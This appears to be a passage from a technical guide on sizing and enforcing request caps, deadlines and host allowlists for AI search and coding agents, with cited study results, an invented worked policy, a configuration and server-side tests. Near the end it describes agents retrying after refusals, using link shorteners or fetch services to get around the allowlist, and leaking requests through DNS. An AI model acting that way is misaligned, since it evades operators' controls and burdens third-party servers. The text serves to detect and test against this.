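The operator can then test any cap on the recorded runs without running the agents again. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) did this with about 6,000 runs of coding agents in *Done, But Still Working*. A rule that only ends a run can't change what the agent did before that point, so the operator can cut each recorded run at request 80 and check whether the answer had already arrived. Comparing rules on the same runs is also more precise, so Yang and colleagues needed 56 tasks to detect a change of two percentage points, compared with about 1,200 using fresh runs. The method doesn't work if the agent knows about the cap, because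 it may then change what it does from the first request onward.

### How much further attempts add

On search tasks, most of the benefit usually comes from the first searches. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They checked how many of the correct runs had found a document containing the answer after a given number of searches. By this measure, a cap of 20 searches would have kept 86.3 to 92.4 per cent of correct answers, depending on the model, and a cap of 40 would have kept 97.0 to 99.8 per cent. The true figures could be lower, because an agent that has found the right document may need more searches before it settles on the answer.

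Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and roughly half or more of the wrong runs never found a document with the answer. A cap therefore mostly cuts runs that were going to fail.

Liu and colleagues also tested four of the models on the live web, with a different set of questions. The most accurate model made about 65 calls per question there, compared with about 22 on the fixed collection. Some of that difference may come from the questions, but an operator who measures on stored pages shouldn't assume the same cap suits live ones.

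*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* varied the cap itself, with very different results for two kinds of task:

| Task and model | Cap | Average used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 searches | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| | 50 searches | 14.0 | 12.4% |
| | 100 searches | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| Fixing software, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 tool calls | 46.0 | 36.8% |
| | 60 tool calls | 50.7 | 53.2% |
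| | 70 tool calls | 53.6 | 63.0% |

Doubling the search cap from 50 to 100 gained 0.2 percentage points, which is well within the noise. On the software tasks, allowing 20 more calls gained 26 points. The search agent typically stopped long before its cap, while the coding agent used 46 of its 50 calls on average, so its cap was cutting off a lot of useful work.

The curve for search is flat partly because the agent gave up early. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) reports 48.6 per cent on the same search benchmark for a system with a larger budget. That system averaged 150.7 steps per question, often with several tool calls in one step, so a cap of 50 would have severely limited it.

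At the other extreme, *AutoSearch* (2026) found that a small model needed one search for simple questions and up to three for questions that combine several facts. Searching more than that made its answers worse. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (2025) found that one model's accuracy levelled off after 8 tool calls. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a simulated search engine to count the new facts each search found. On the same task, one agent found almost nothing new from its sixteenth search onwards, while another was still finding new facts in runs of 24 searches, with no sharp decline.

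More attempts can also make the answer worse. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), the factual accuracy of GPT-5.4's research reports fell from 79 to 46 per cent as tool calls rose from 2 to 10, although the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

Some evidence also favours long searches. *SciExplore* (2026) found that systems that searched more scored higher on scientific questions. But it compared different products, so other differences between them may explain the higher scores.

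Task difficulty can mislead an operator in the opposite direction, by making long runs look hopeless. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), every coding agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. This pattern comes from mixing hard tasks with easy ones, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often. When several agents attempted the same task, those that succeeded took more steps on average, 44.0 against 39.6. On search questions, however, Liu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found that the correct agents searched less. An operator should therefore draw a separate curve for each kind of task. The operator also should not copy a number from any of these studies, because they count searches, steps or tool calls, not network requests.

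### A worked policy

This example is invented. An operator records 1,000 runs on questions about housing, with a recording limit of 200 requests. 800 of them find the right answer by permitted means:

| Requests | Successful runs finished by then | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 540 | 540 |
| 40 | 735 | 195 |
| 60 | 784 | 49 |
| 70 | 792 | 8 |
| 200 | 800 | 8 |

The 792 runs in the fourth row, 99 per cent of the successful ones, also finished within 12 minutes. That works out to about one request every ten seconds, an ordinary pace for agents. In the search logs that *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses, 56 per cent of requests came within ten seconds of the previous one.

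The operator adds a margin and sets the cap at 80 requests and the deadline at 15 minutes. At most 8 of the 800 successful runs needed more than 80 requests, so the cap could lose at most 1 per cent of successes. It would lose fewer if some of those 8 finished between request 71 and request 80. The deadline adds nothing to this maximum, because the same 792 runs met both limits. (With only 8 runs in the tail, chance matters, and the true share could be as high as 2 per cent.)

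Raising the cap from 80 to 150 would recover at most 8 answers, while the 200 runs that fail anyway could each send 70 more requests, or 14,000 in total. That is 1,750 requests per recovered answer, mostly from agents that have run out of ordinary methods. This is too many for a routine statistic, but it could be justified if somebody would have to spend a day finding each missing answer. The operator can then give those tasks their own higher cap, preferably on stored copies.

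The 1 per cent covers only the cap and the deadline. The operator also plans to limit each run to six named hosts and 25 requests to each, and has to check those rules against the recorded runs separately. If 40 of the 800 successful runs got their answer from a host outside those six, the host list would block 5 per cent of the successful runs.

The margins are small, 14 per cent on requests and 25 per cent on time, because a figure that covers 99 per cent of successful runs already allows for ordinary variation between runs. An operator without records needs a much larger margin. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tried to predict the cost of a new programming task from a single trial run. He had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the true cost under 90 per cent of the other combinations of instructions and settings. With ten trial runs, he still had to multiply it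 by 1.7. So for a new kind of task, doubling the first measurement is a reasonable start, and the operator can tighten the limit as records accumulate.

People who mainly want to save money choose much tighter caps. *EET* (2026) describes a rule by Gao and Peng that stops a coding agent at the 25th percentile of earlier run lengths (the length a quarter of them stayed within), then allows one extension to the 50th. If new runs are as long as the old ones, about half will hit the second limit.

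### The policy as a configuration

Written out for the enforcement point, the invented policy looks like this:

```
task_type: housing_statistics
requests_per_run: 80
requests_per_host_per_run: 25
attempts_per_identical_request: 3
minutes_per_run: 15
allowed_hosts:
  - stats.example
  - tables.example
  - housing-ministry.example
  - regions.example
  - census.example
  - world-data.example
requests_per_host_per_hour_all_runs: 500
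at_limit: end_run
new_budget_on_restart: no
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| task_type | Applies these numbers to housing questions only, since other tasks have other curves |
| requests_per_run | Refuses the 81st request, counting helpers and automatic retries |
| requests_per_host_per_run | Keeps one run from spending its whole allowance on one site; it takes at least four hosts to use all 80 |
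| attempts_per_identical_request | Allows the original request and two retries |
| minutes_per_run | Ends the run 15 minutes after it starts, including time spent waiting |
| allowed_hosts | Refuses every host that is not one of these six |
| requests_per_host_per_hour_all_runs | Makes all runs share one allowance for each host, over any 60 minutes |
| at_limit | Ends the run when its 80 requests or 15 minutes are gone |
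| new_budget_on_restart | Gives a restarted run only what was left |

On its own, the limit of 25 requests per host would let 200 simultaneous runs send 5,000 requests to one site. The shared limit cuts this to 500 an hour, or only 2.5 for each run. If a housing question normally takes ten requests to the statistics office, the fleet can answer 50 questions an hour. If all 200 runs start together, most will still be waiting for their turn when the deadline ends them. Queuing the tasks and starting about 50 an hour is better, as is serving the most commonly requested pages from stored copies.

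After any change, the operator should check the limits at the point where they are enforced instead of relying on the configuration file. *Rate limits and diagnostic budgets* reports that one of yorishiro-proxy's commands for changing rate limits removes every limit that the user leaves out. Someone who uses it to adjust the overall rate can therefore accidentally delete the agent's per-host limit, although the upper bounds in the operator's start-up file stay in force. The proxy can report the limits in effect and the number of requests so far.

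### Five tests on the operator's own servers

The operator should run these tests only against servers it owns, because if a limit fails, the agent will send the excess requests to whatever server it is contacting. The operator puts the test servers on a temporary copy of the host list and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

The first tests of the limit should use a script in place of the model. A model might stop on its own after two refusals, and the test would then pass even if the limit didn't work. The script runs where the agent would run, with the same tools and network access, and keeps sending requests as fast as it can.

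| Test | What the script does | Expected count at the receiving server |
|---|---|---|
| A server that refuses everything with a 403 | Asks for a page, then tries 50 changed addresses | 1 |
| A server that never answers | Asks for one page ten times, then for other pages until the run ends | 3 for the first page, 25 in total, no connection open after 15 minutes |
| A listed server that redirects to an unlisted one | Asks for the redirected page once | 1 at the first server, 0 at the second |
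| A restart after the budget is spent | Uses 80 requests on four servers, then starts again under the same task number | 80 across the four servers, before and after the restart |
| 200 runs at once | Sends 25 requests from each run to one server | 500 in the first hour |

The run should also end in the right state. The record should read "not obtainable by permitted means" after the first test and "out of requests or time" after the second and fourth. In the third, the script should get a refusal but still be able to use the other listed hosts. In the last, runs still waiting for their share at the deadline should end as "out of requests or time".

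Tests should count requests at the receiving server, because the agent's report can leave some out. The enforcement point's log is better than the agent's report, but it can't show requests that went around it. If the log records 80 requests and the servers received 86, six bypassed the enforcement point.

The server has to record each request when it arrives. Many web servers log a request only when it is complete, so in the second test the log could stay empty while connections pile up. Before each test, the operator should send one ordinary request from outside the agent's environment and check that the server records it, because a count of zero could otherwise mean that the server was switched off.

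A wrong count often shows where the fault is. Nine copies of the first page in the second test suggest that two layers each make three attempts. In the last test, a total of 503 requests suggests that several runs read the shared count before any of them added to it, and a total of 1,000 suggests two gateways with separate counts. For the redirect test, the operator can also run the name server for the unlisted host. If a lookup arrives there, the agent can still send messages out through DNS, even though the web server received nothing.

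Once the script passes, the operator should repeat the tests with the real agent and its supervisor program, because the script can't show whether the supervisor files the same task again under a new number.

### Signs in the logs that a limit is wrong

If many runs end at the cap, the cap may be too low, or the agent may be working on questions it can't answer. You can't tell which from the share of runs alone. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, 43 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs used up a cap of 30 searches. Raising the cap to 100 cut that share to under 3 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 9.0 to 10.0 per cent. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on Korean questions, GPT-5.5 used an average of 9.2 of its 10 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. Doubling the cap for two other models lowered one's accuracy by 1 per cent and raised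 the other's by 4 per cent.

To check whether the cap is too low, the operator can repeat 50 runs that ended at the cap, using stored pages and twice the allowance. If 20 of them now succeed, the cap is too low. If only one does, the problem is the questions or the agent's searches.

A limit that no run reaches is also worth checking. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition between models, set limits of 30 turns and one dollar per round. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the cost limit. The turn limit therefore caused nearly all the cutoffs on those tasks, though the cost limit is still useful as a backstop.

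Refusals followed by changed requests to the same host are more serious. After a 403, the log should contain no further attempts to get that material. If it does, either the stop rule isn't working or the site sends its refusals in a form that the enforcement point doesn't recognise. A program can look for such sequences with a measure that Liu and colleagues use for search queries. It divides the number of words two queries share by the number of different words in both. They call a score of 0.85 or more a repeat and a score below 0.25 a new angle. "Housing completions 2025 table" and "housing completions 2025 spreadsheet" share three words out of five, a score of 0.6, so the second counts as a rewording of the first. For web addresses, the operator would compare the parts between slashes and symbols and find suitable thresholds by trial.

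Exact repeats are easier to find, but some may not appear in the agent's tool log. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), 16.2 per cent of tool calls were exact repeats when agents had only separate tools, and 4.0 per cent when they also had a command line. The second figure may have been lower because one command can contain many repeated operations, each of which would still reach the enforcement point as a request.

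New destinations late in a run are suspicious because useful evidence tends to come early. In the runs that Liu and colleagues recorded, agents had found about half as much after five searches as they had after 25. A host that first appears at request 65 is more likely to be a sign that the agent has run out of ideas, unless the approved sources have a fixed order, in which case the last one will naturally appear late. With an allowlist, attempts to reach unapproved hosts show up as refusals, which do no harm but are worth reading. If agents in forty runs all request the same regional housing agency, that suggests the list is too short. Attempts to reach a link shortener or a page-fetching service suggest that agents are looking for a way around the list, and somebody should read those runs in full.

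### When to measure again

Changing the model can greatly change how much an agent searches. In *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), the larger model issued up to 265 per cent more searches than a smaller one, and the longest run had 186 steps. Settings can matter as much. *DeepStress* (2026) found that GPT-based agents searched far more at high reasoning effort than at low, and generally even more when the documents they found were poor.

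Changing an agent's instructions can change how many turns it needs. When Smékal replaced a detailed task description with a bare summary of what the user wanted, agents took 16 per cent more turns to succeed. A product team that shortens a prompt may therefore push some runs over the cap without knowing it.

The deadline may need to change when an agent gets new tools. In *W&D* (2026), an agent that made one tool call at a time averaged 1,523 seconds per question and got 66 per cent right. With three calls at a time, it averaged 904 seconds and got 68 per cent right. A 15-minute (900-second) deadline is shorter than either average and would have ended a large share of both sets of runs.

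The operator can't learn from old recordings how an agent behaves after any of these changes, so it needs new runs. Until it has them, the old limits should stay in force. If the old limits are too tight for the new model, within a day runs will start ending at the cap, and the operator will see this in the log.
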